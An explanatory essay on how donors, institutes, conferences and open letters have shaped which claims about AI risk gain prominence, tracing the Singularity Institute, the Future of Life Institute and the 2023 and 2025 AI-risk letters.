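# How funding, institutes and conferences affect which claims about AI risk are heard

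## How money can change which claims are heard

Since 2000, a few private donors, foundations and technology companies have paid for most of the institutes, conferences, fellowships and campaigns that discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Critics say this arrangement rewards dramatic claims, above all that AI could wipe out humanity, over careful argument. Its defenders reply that such claims spread because AI improved quickly and serious people came to believe them. Money can affect which claims are heard even when everyone in the debate is honest.

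### Two fields and a movement

The AI safety field consists of the researchers, institutes and donors mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The most extreme of these concerns is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The AI ethics field consists of the researchers and institutes mainly concerned with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and decisions for which nobody is accountable. Both fields have older roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering, but they took their present shape from the mid-2010s onward, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026).

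Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. They say safety researchers see a problem of control, while ethics researchers see a problem of justice. Their interests partly overlap, since both groups want to know why an opaque system produced the output it did.

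The two fields seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one field, but roughly half of the authors with two or more papers had touched on both fields' topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted papers by how they treat the other field and found that 95.4% did not engage with it at all.

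Many AI ethics researchers argue that talk of unlikely future catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are already happening, often to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. The other side complains that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for engineers to implement. Because the distraction argument is about who gets attention and money, a dispute between the fields easily becomes a dispute about their funders.

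Much of the AI safety money comes from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find where money and careers do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff's history of AI safety philanthropy, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Many in the movement treat preventing extinction as a moral priority because so many future lives depend on it. Campos and Schiff warn that broad descriptions of the two fields misrepresent many of the individuals in them, and the same caution applies to descriptions of effective altruists.

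### Who pays

Private donors are the largest outside funders of AI safety work. The estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list for people who seek or give grants, add up to a little over $500 million for 2025, though many of them are best guesses. About 70% of the total came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund with a fortune from Facebook. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

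Technology companies hire researchers, sponsor university work and, increasingly, give money away. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has said it will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. The company will own the fund outright and so keep control of its decisions, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026).

Governments began funding this work later. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, has £66 million a year and can also award more than £15 million in grants. In October 2026, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, promised it another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

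These kinds of payer overlap. The same British package includes a public biosecurity laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. When OpenAI needed outsiders to examine a serious incident involving its own AI agents, it brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by donor grants. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that the next large influx of donor money will come from shares in the companies that such groups examine. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), the grantmaker Austin Chen suspects that some leading donors' fortunes already depend heavily on AI. A donor who is formally independent of every AI company can still lose a great deal if AI shares fall.

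### Prominence

Prominence is how much attention a claim gets. One can measure it by news coverage, citations, audience size, conference time or mentions in policy. A claim can be prominent without being true or widely believed. For example, nearly everyone has heard the claim that the Earth is flat, but almost nobody accepts it.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. AI safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%. The sharpest rise in the safety share was from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers deal with how models work inside, how to attack them to find faults, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers fall under headings such as deceptive AI, dangerous capabilities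 or biological risk. A field can therefore become prominent while its most alarming claims remain rare in its own publications, though those claims may still lead the news.

### Choosing people

Money can change which claims are prominent in four main ways, of which the choice of people is probably the easiest to underestimate. Funders decide who gets a fellowship, a salary or an invitation. When their choices change which views an audience hears without changing anyone's mind, this is called a selection effect. Field-building, which means paying for the courses, fellowships, forums and events that bring newcomers into a subject, can have the same effect on a larger scale.

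In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2022), the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argue that industry money can bias a whole community of medical researchers without corrupting any of them, provided that they use varied methods and the system rewards merit. According to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, companies often get the policy results they want without fraud.

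Zócalo Public Square takes an example from Holman and Bruner about irregular heartbeats, which often precede heart attacks. In the 1970s, researchers began testing drugs to suppress them. Scientists could measure a drug's effect by counting irregular beats or deaths, and both methods were respectable. To get favourable results, a company needed only to fund the scientists whose method already favoured its drug. In a large 1989 trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

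In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 researchers hold view A and 900 hold view B. Each produces one paper, so view A accounts for 10% of papers. A funder then pays 50 researchers who hold view A and 10 who hold view B to work full time, and each of those 60 now produces five papers.

| | Funded researchers | Papers from them | Papers from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 50 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
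| View B | 10 | 50 | 890 | 940 |

Now 300 of the 1,240 papers, or about 24%, express view A. Nobody changed their mind, and every paper may be as careful as before. View A's share rose because the funder chose disproportionately from group A. If the funder had paid 6 people from group A and 54 from group B, in proportion to the groups' sizes, there would still be 1,240 papers, but view A's share would have stayed at 10%.

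Fair hiring can increase the imbalance. Suppose universities fill the next generation's 1,000 posts in proportion to published papers, a crude way of rewarding merit. About 242 posts go to holders of view A, and the same sixty grants, split as before, then raise their share of papers to about 36%. Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding, the obvious remedy, makes the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions.

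Selection also affects a single invitation. Suppose ten researchers honestly estimate the chance of some disaster. Each has seen different evidence and made different mistakes, so their estimates form a bell curve around an average. If an organiser invites the researcher with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean. With a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the audience hears about 28%. With a hundred researchers, the gap grows to about 2.5 standard deviations. An organiser who preferred reassurance and invited the lowest of the ten would mislead the audience by the same amount in the other direction.

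### Topics, reach and silence

A funder can change what an organization works on without changing its staff. "Nonprofits tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is," the Cornell scholar Sarah Wolfolds said in the eNCA article, adding that other causes can become neglected. The staff may keep the same beliefs but write their next proposal on a subject that has funding.

Public money can also change which claims are heard, sometimes unintentionally. Science agencies typically average their reviewers' scores, which favours safer projects because unusual ones seldom get high marks from everyone. Shrader (2023) offers this as an explanation for the agencies' reputation for caution. The biomedical researchers surveyed for Shrader's work preferred to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed.

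Funders can pay to bring claims to a larger audience without changing the researchers or what they study. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend that amount on journalism about AI. Even if the journalists believe everything they write, readers will see more stories about AI than they otherwise would have.

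People who depend on a funder may also leave out a criticism because they guess the funder would dislike it, without writing anything false. If they guess wrong, a funder who would have welcomed the criticism doesn't hear it. This self-censorship requires no contract or threat, unlike the open pressure that the McGraw Center's *Public Universities Get an Education in Private Industry* describes, where corporate funders want contracts that stop academics from publishing their own studies. The temptation to self-censor should be stronger where one funder supplies most of a field's money, because there are fewer other places to seek funding.

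### Why funding does not refute a claim

Funding a claim does not make it false. Whether an AI system could escape human control depends on the system and the people running it, not on whether someone receives a grant for saying it could. Donors pay people who think extinction is a real possibility, and companies and universities pay people who think it is nonsense. If funding made claims false, both groups would be wrong, which is impossible because one denies what the other claims.

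Readers cannot tell from the numbers above whether view A or view B is correct. The funder may have examined the evidence carefully and backed the better view, in which case the money improved the literature.

Funding affects how much one can learn by counting the papers or speakers that support a claim. A reader who sees view A in 24% of papers would be mistaken to infer that 24% of researchers hold it, but can avoid this mistake by checking the papers' arguments instead. Similarly, a conference listener who knows how the organiser chose the speaker, and how widely the ten estimates spread, can subtract the 1.5 standard deviations from the speaker's estimate to get a fair figure. Outsiders rarely know either, which is a good reason for funders and organisers to publish how they choose.

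### Rival explanations

When funding for a claim and attention to it rise together, the attention may have other causes. The most obvious is that AI became more capable. People who had never thought about AI risk used ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, and warnings that had sounded like science fiction seemed less remote.

Another objection is that speakers believe what they say and would say it unpaid. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left a job at Google in 2023 to warn about AI risk, which is hard to explain as an attempt to make money. Sincerity is good evidence that speakers haven't been bribed, but much weaker evidence that funding doesn't affect who is heard, because funders can still choose which sincere people to support.

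Donors may also follow attention instead of creating it. Campos and Schiff report that major funders rapidly increased their grants for AI policy after ChatGPT set off a surge of public interest. Coefficient Giving's own account partly fits this. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of over $1 billion for 2026, and lists rapid AI progress among the reasons. Most of that money came after the turn in Silva's series. But by Campos and Schiff's count, the foundation had already granted $330 million in the field by 2023, and some of that money trained people who were ready to speak when media attention grew. Advances in AI capability could therefore explain when the public started listening, even if earlier grants influenced who was there to be heard, and dates alone cannot separate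 these effects.

Better evidence comes from asking what would have happened without the grant. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher named Alice. If ten other teams are pursuing her question, paying her adds little, because somebody else would have found her results. To apply the same test to prominence, one could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it, and see whose ideas spread. One could also look at what happens when funding ends for unrelated reasons, as it did in 2022 when the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX ended its Future Fund. If advances in AI capability are the main cause of attention, it should jump after major product releases, including in countries and newspapers that no AI safety donor funds. If donors follow attention, grants should rise after coverage does.

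It is fairly easy to check whether people changed their minds after receiving funding, by comparing what they wrote before and after. Self-censorship is harder to check because it leaves no written record. The closest evidence comes from anonymous surveys and from what people say once they no longer need the funder.

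## The Singularity Institute and its early patrons, 2000 to 2014

In the early 2000s hardly anyone would fund work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as a person at every mental task, and even fewer would fund work on its dangers. Most universities and governments ignored both subjects. At the end of the decade GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities, complained that many people still laughed off the risks.

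The first institute to address those dangers therefore depended on donations from individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, naming it after the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve explosively. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to Campos and Schiff, it first aimed to speed up the development of AGI, then shifted in 2005 to protecting people from it.

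*Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopedia article preserved on a blog, gives an idea of the institute's early scale. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000. That summer the institute launched a website about the morality of AI, two days before the release of *I, Robot*, a film about rebellious machines. In early 2005 it moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley.

### Thiel and the budgets

The Singularity Institute's main patron was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who by then ran a hedge fund. He offered to match donations up to $100,000, and the fundraising drive closed in February 2006 with $200,000. The institute planned to spend the money on staff, another research fellow and a conference at Stanford. In 2007 Thiel gave another $125,000, and two other donors together gave almost $200,000.

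Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky 2011), the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. Visiting fellows got room and board and, in a few cases, $1,500 a month.

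For the years from 2010, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the institute's tax filings:

| Year | Donations | Income from programmes | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,238,000 | $7,000 | $948,000 |

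Spending over the five years totaled about $4.6 million, less than 1% of the estimated amount AI safety funders gave in 2025. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $1,627,000 in total gifts from the Thiel Foundation.

Thiel probably wasn't funding the institute for its warnings. Karnofsky, who had watched him speak, thought he wanted faster innovation and probably disagreed with the institute about AI. Thiel's later remarks are consistent with this. In 2023 he remembered the institute as a group that had pushed for faster progress with a little care, and complained that it had since turned Luddite. A year later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he disliked effective altruists but thought "this time around they are winning the arguments", according to the transcript in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). If Karnofsky was right, the largest early donor to work on AI risk helped to spread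 a claim he did not believe, and later regretted it.

Oxford University was the exception among universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005 (Campos and Schiff give 2003) to study all threats to human survival, including AI. Its first funding came through a new Oxford school endowed by James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing. As part of a university, the institute filed no tax return of its own, so its early budgets are harder to trace than the Singularity Institute's. It could offer researchers an Oxford affiliation, which Yudkowsky's group could not have obtained even with Thiel's money.

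### The Singularity Summits

The institute organized the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with their machines. The speakers included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's self-driving car team. Two other speakers, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, had little enthusiasm for the singularity.

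The second Summit began with a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco, followed by two days of talks at the Palace of Fine Arts. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes a party of about 100 people from the technology world. The magazine's reporter met Thiel for the first time that evening and later published an interview with him. The Summits brought together a donor, engineers he might invest in and journalists who might write about them, with Yudkowsky's small staff as hosts.

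Admission to the Summits was free at first. From 2008 the institute charged for tickets and took sponsors, and by 2010 the event brought in slightly more than it cost. Most of the programme income in the table came from the Summits. Popular Science, the Guardian and TIME covered the Summits or their themes.

That attention did not necessarily help the claim that AI could kill everyone. It seemed to Karnofsky that Kurzweil, the best-known speaker, thought of safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions, and saw no need for the special theory that the institute was trying to develop. Karnofsky also noticed that many impressive people spoke at the Summits but few of them endorsed the institute's mission. A programme that broad is some evidence that the Summits did not favour alarming views, and if anything the audience heard more optimism about AI than the hosts felt.

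At the end of 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the Singularity name to Singularity University, a company that runs courses for executives. The institute's programme income fell from $295,000 to about $1,000. It turned to small workshops for mathematicians, which drew far less attention.

### An introduction

The best-known result of the Summits was Thiel's meeting with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. In 2010 they were starting DeepMind, a London company intended to build AGI, and went to the United States to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested. A *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives this sequence, and Campos and Schiff agree about the introduction to Thiel and the investment. Alton's Spectator article, *The end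 is nigh*, is a little more careful and credits Yudkowsky with "a role" in the introduction.

Another *Book review* of Mallaby reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in DeepMind partly because so few others would have. By late 2012 he had declined to invest more because he found the company too expensive and, surprisingly for that time, too mainstream. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Yudkowsky thought that AGI would probably be disastrous unless someone first solved a very hard problem, yet he helped DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI, find funding. Alton writes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The people who feared AGI and the people who wanted to build it were then nearly the only ones who took it seriously, so they went to the same events and asked the same rich men for money. How much the introduction mattered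 depends on whether DeepMind would have found another backer. It might have, since Google bought it four years later, though perhaps not as early.

Other AGI researchers had no patron like Thiel. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since the 1980s, took money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel puts the total at about $360,000 between 2001 and 2016. The largest item was $100,000 for a year's research fellowship at the University of New Mexico, and smaller ones included $10,000 to sponsor a conference in 2009 and $3,000 for drinks and snacks at another in 2016. Goertzel writes that about $100,000 came after Epstein's sentencing in 2008 and the rest before, but the amounts in his year-by-year list add up to $100,000 before and about $260,000 after.

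Goertzel says he was struggling to pay the rent when he met Epstein, and that he approached hundreds of possible funders over the years without looking closely into any of them. This is a believable account of how a shortage of money affects people's judgment about donors, but it has almost no bearing on claims about AI risk. Epstein's money went towards building AGI, and Goertzel had publicly disputed the Singularity Institute's view that such a machine would destroy humanity by default. The only item on the list that passed through the institute was $2,000 for a videographer in 2009, about 0.3% of its receipts that year.

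### A funder who wanted better arguments

Karnofsky spent about two years examining whether to recommend the institute to GiveWell's donors. In June 2010 he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the institute was a poor place to give, and that he would attend that year's Summit to learn more.

At the interview in 2011 he accepted many of the staff's most controversial views, but he lacked evidence that they were the right people to act on them. He asked for something outsiders could judge, such as publications, patents or a commercial product. The staff agreed about publications but were wary of patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI might bring the danger closer. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but secrecy also makes it hard to tell a strong research group from a weak one.

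The Singularity Institute named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as endorsers. Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, had found none and had become a donor. Karnofsky then debated Tallinn too, and GiveWell (2011) published the exchange. Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to spread the ideas, and hoped for practical tools such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down a misbehaving AGI.

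In May 2012 Karnofsky posted his conclusions on LessWrong, a discussion site that had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays. Karnofsky (2012) summarizes the institute's argument that an AGI will probably pursue some fixed goal and will be too powerful for anyone to stop. Because most possible goals leave no room for what people value, the institute argued, someone must work out in advance how to give the AGI a "Friendly" goal, one compatible with human wishes.

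Karnofsky's first objection was that this plan was itself extremely dangerous. Even if the institute proved its design Friendly and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof, he thought switching the machine on would have a more than 90% chance of causing catastrophe, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine. A program can calculate which action would best serve some purpose and then either report the answer, as a tool does, or carry it out, as an agent does. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides what to do. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky asked why AGI should be different. His last main objection was that the institute's scenario required many separate things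 to be true, and he gave odds of more than 90% that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be irrelevant.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool does not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator commented that when one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer so that he doesn't have to approve each step. Another commenter added that people who follow a long, complicated plan without understanding it are hardly in control, even if the machine only wrote the plan.

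The administrator's prediction has held up. Companies began with chatbots that answer questions and now sell agents that act for their users. Karnofsky was right to doubt another part of the institute's picture, since those systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing and nobody wrote a goal into them by hand.

His complaints about the organization were harsher. He said it had published a great deal without answering basic objections and seemed to believe, without much evidence, that its members were unusually rational. He also pointed out that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Both he and the institute's leaders rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world justifies a donation. He advised donors who cared about extinction to set their money aside for other groups in the field, partly because losing donations would give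 the institute a reason to improve.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the institute's director, read a draft and largely agreed, saying that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had never clearly answered in writing. In the comments he listed improvements, including combined bank accounts that several people now checked. He also recalled telephoning the institute's advisers and hearing from most of them that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had been unable to run the organization and had known it, and said that donations had kept it going until it found someone who could. Donors who kept giving had therefore funded years of poor management as well as the recovery.

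Karnofsky's treatment of the institute doesn't fit well with the charge that money in this field rewards drama. The institute made about the most dramatic claim possible, and a sympathetic funder turned it down for arguing badly. But the accounts show little financial harm from the refusal. Donations rose by half in 2012 and by another third in 2013, either because donors ignored Karnofsky or because the repairs reassured them. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky is still pressing the leaders on who is doing what, and Yudkowsky says that he needs to write up the open problems quickly, perhaps on Facebook. Three years later Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then led, gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

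### Concepts and a book

The early donors' few million dollars brought AI risk little publicity but helped give the field a good deal of its vocabulary. Campos and Schiff trace the field's continued use of "alignment" (making an AI's goals match human ones) and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) to the institutes in California and Oxford. They also report the criticism that only a minority of the members had technical backgrounds in AI, so some of the ideas might not fit real systems. Because so few people were paid to think about the subject, those who were could set its terms with almost no opposition.

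Bostrom brought the ideas to a wide public. He had discussed them with Yudkowsky's circle on mailing lists for more than a decade, and he drew on the work of both institutes for *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in July 2014. Elon Musk read it that summer and began paying for AI safety research the following January.

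## The Future of Life Institute, famous signatories and open letters

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had given money to the Singularity Institute, founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in March 2014 with four others, including the physicist Max Tegmark. Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* gives its purpose as reducing existential risk, particularly from advanced AI. FLI began with volunteers and about $200,000. It became known for bringing donors, researchers and celebrities together, first at conferences and then as signatories of open letters.

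### Puerto Rico and Musk's gift

In January 2015 FLI invited about 80 AI researchers, company leaders, economists and lawyers to Puerto Rico. According to *2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting. By the end, nearly all the guests had signed an open letter. Thousands of others signed later, including Elon Musk, physicist Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The signatories asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and endorsed a longer document on research priorities. They did not mention extinction, so researchers who thought Bostrom's book was fantasy could sign without embarrassment.

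Musk, who also advised a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, then gave FLI $10 million for research grants. In the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them. Reporters put the famous names first. Fortune (2015) began its article on the grants with the fear of AI that Hawking, Bill Gates and Musk shared, though none of them was an AI researcher.

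Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 received money, about $7 million in all. Musk's gift supplied roughly $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The winners included a member of Yudkowsky's institute, but also people working on AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of automation and human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy found that the reviewers had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety field.

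FLI told finalists in the grant round that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong groups withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly why the winners included so little deep learning, the method later used to build ChatGPT. It also complained that FLI, which was asking Open Philanthropy for money at the time, had made the pool of proposals sound stronger than it was.

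### Asilomar

FLI held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy among the sponsors. The first day covered jobs and the economy. The second day covered human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in the afternoon. The last morning covered law and ethics. Guests could come for the other subjects and still hear respected colleagues discuss superintelligence seriously.

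The guests held a wider range of views than the later quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics would suggest. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, both sceptical of extinction warnings, spoke at the conference. So did Kate Crawford, who founded the AI Now Institute that year to study the social effects of AI with Meredith Whittaker, who also attended. Other guests included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who now run three of the largest AI developers. The guests agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a nonbinding resolution in 2018.

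### Pledges and payments

Gift announcements tend to use the largest available number. FLI had to spend the first $6 million of Musk's gift evenly over three years. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, FLI's total contributions in 2015 were only $2.1 million.

The gap between money promised and money given was far wider at OpenAI, which Musk, Altman and others launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI announced that its backers, including Thiel, had committed $1 billion. In an email that OpenAI later published, Musk had argued for a figure much bigger than $100 million, to avoid sounding hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not give. In 2023 he wrote that he had donated $100 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* recounts. Under questioning in 2026 he put the sum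 at $38 million, less than 4% of the $1 billion committed. OpenAI has said it received a little over $130 million from all donors.

Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission and lost because he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He testified that he had given more than money. *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I contributed my reputation." The claim was self-serving but probably true. A new laboratory with Musk's name and a billion-dollar headline could recruit people who might have ignored the same laboratory with $38 million.

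FLI's own wealth came from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum and had been a guest at Asilomar. The anonymous founder of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent him half of all the coins. In 2021 Buterin gave away a large part of them, including some to FLI. Such gifts are hard to value because a charity records the market price on the day it receives the coins, but selling many of them lowers the price. Fortune (2021) reported a 33% drop after one of Buterin's gifts that May.

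| Year | Contributions to FLI | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million | $0.6 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |

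Wikipedia still lists FLI's endowment as $665.8 million, dated 2021. But FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* show that it lost $123.6 million on selling assets that year and another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022. Subtracting both losses from the $670.5 million leaves about $396 million, or 59%. This is a rough figure, since a little of the money came from elsewhere and some of the losses may not have been on Buterin's coins.

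In 2022 FLI granted $372.7 million to other charities, which is why its own assets look small afterwards. It probably kept access to some of that money. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million while raising little, and covered the difference from "funds functioning as an endowment", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. Its own net assets were far too small for that. ProPublica also lists Tegmark's pay since 2023 as coming from related organisations, so such organisations presumably hold much of the money Buterin donated.

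FLI says that Buterin has no role in its decisions, and it refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's. With an endowment this large, FLI doesn't need to please donors or persuade new ones. In 2024 it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors, according to an earlier version of *Finances*.

The money let FLI spend $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, roughly three times as much as the year before. FLI also pays people who make online videos about AI. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026) describes a private meeting in New Orleans where FLI brought together about 90 leaders from the left and right. The meeting led to an $8 million advertising campaign and a declaration backed by more than 700 public figures. Famous signatories had drawn attention for much less money in 2015, when FLI's open letter reached the BBC, the Financial Times and WIRED in a year when its total spending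 was $1.7 million.

### How a letter becomes news

An open letter turns an argument that researchers have been making for ten years into news by giving reporters a dated event to cover. The organisers write a short text and collect signatures in private, usually starting with the best-known people, because each famous name makes the next one easier to get. They send reporters the text in advance, on condition that nobody publishes before a set hour, so that many outlets run the story at the same time. Reporters can then quote most of the text, put the most famous names in the headline and call a critic for comment. Over the following days, ministers and companies respond and more people sign, and each development gives reporters another story.

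Readers of an open letter can see who signed it, but not how many people the organisers asked or how many of them refused. Eight hundred signatures might represent most of a profession or a small part of it.

FLI and the Center for AI Safety organised the three best-known letters about advanced AI. The Center, a San Francisco nonprofit, had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

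| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | FLI | Center for AI Safety | FLI |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words | 30 words |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
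| Well-known signatories | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk, Wozniak | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |
| Signatures | Over 1,000 at first, over 30,000 later | Over 350 at first | Over 800 at first, over 130,000 later |

The pause letter was the most specific and met the most resistance. Its signatories also wrote about propaganda and lost jobs, but most of the attention went to their question about whether to build minds that might replace people. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, whose work the letter cited, replied that it focused on imaginary minds and neglected the companies and workers involved in AI now. Some early signatures, including LeCun's, were fake. Musk had set up his own AI company that same month, which made it easy to say that he wanted a pause so his company could catch up.

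Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a statement that made no demands, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Newspapers around the world reported that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone. The three could sign largely because the statement committed them to nothing. When FLI asked for a ban in 2025, none of them signed. FLI attracted a much wider range of public figures, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Many headlines began with Harry and his wife, Meghan, while Hinton and Bengio, whose opinions on the subject were worth more, were named further down.

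### The policy that followed

No large developer paused in 2023. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the European Union's AI law answered the pause letter with their own. They agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention and asked for a world summit. Parliament then added rules for the large models behind chatbots, though its members had been discussing such rules before FLI published its letter.

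The extinction statement is the open letter most likely to have changed policy. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the day it came out that his government was looking at it carefully, and just over a week later he announced the summit held at Bletchley Park that November. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address. But Sunak had discussed existential risk with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before the statement came out, so he might have called the summit anyway. The statement at least made the summit easier to defend, since he could point to the hundreds of scientists who had signed it.

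No country has enacted the ban that the 2025 signatories wanted. The earlier letters led to funding or discussion. The 2015 letter led directly to Musk's grants but not to any law. Later that year, FLI published another letter opposing autonomous weapons, and over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including LeCun and Hassabis. Diplomats at the United Nations were already discussing such weapons and still have not agreed on a treaty.

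### What a famous name adds

Critics say that these campaigns rely on fame instead of argument. The clearest example is Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full AI could end the human race. Reporters repeated this for years, but Hawking's expertise was in black holes, and he was no better placed than other clever readers of Bostrom to notice if the claim was wrong. Musk had more basis for his views because he had watched AI companies up close, but he also had a large financial interest.

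Musk's explanation in 2015 was that he agreed with the researchers. Outsiders are sensible to trust specialists, but their agreement adds no evidence. If a famous physicist signs a letter because eighty researchers did, a reader who counts the physicist as an eighty-first researcher counts some of the same evidence twice.

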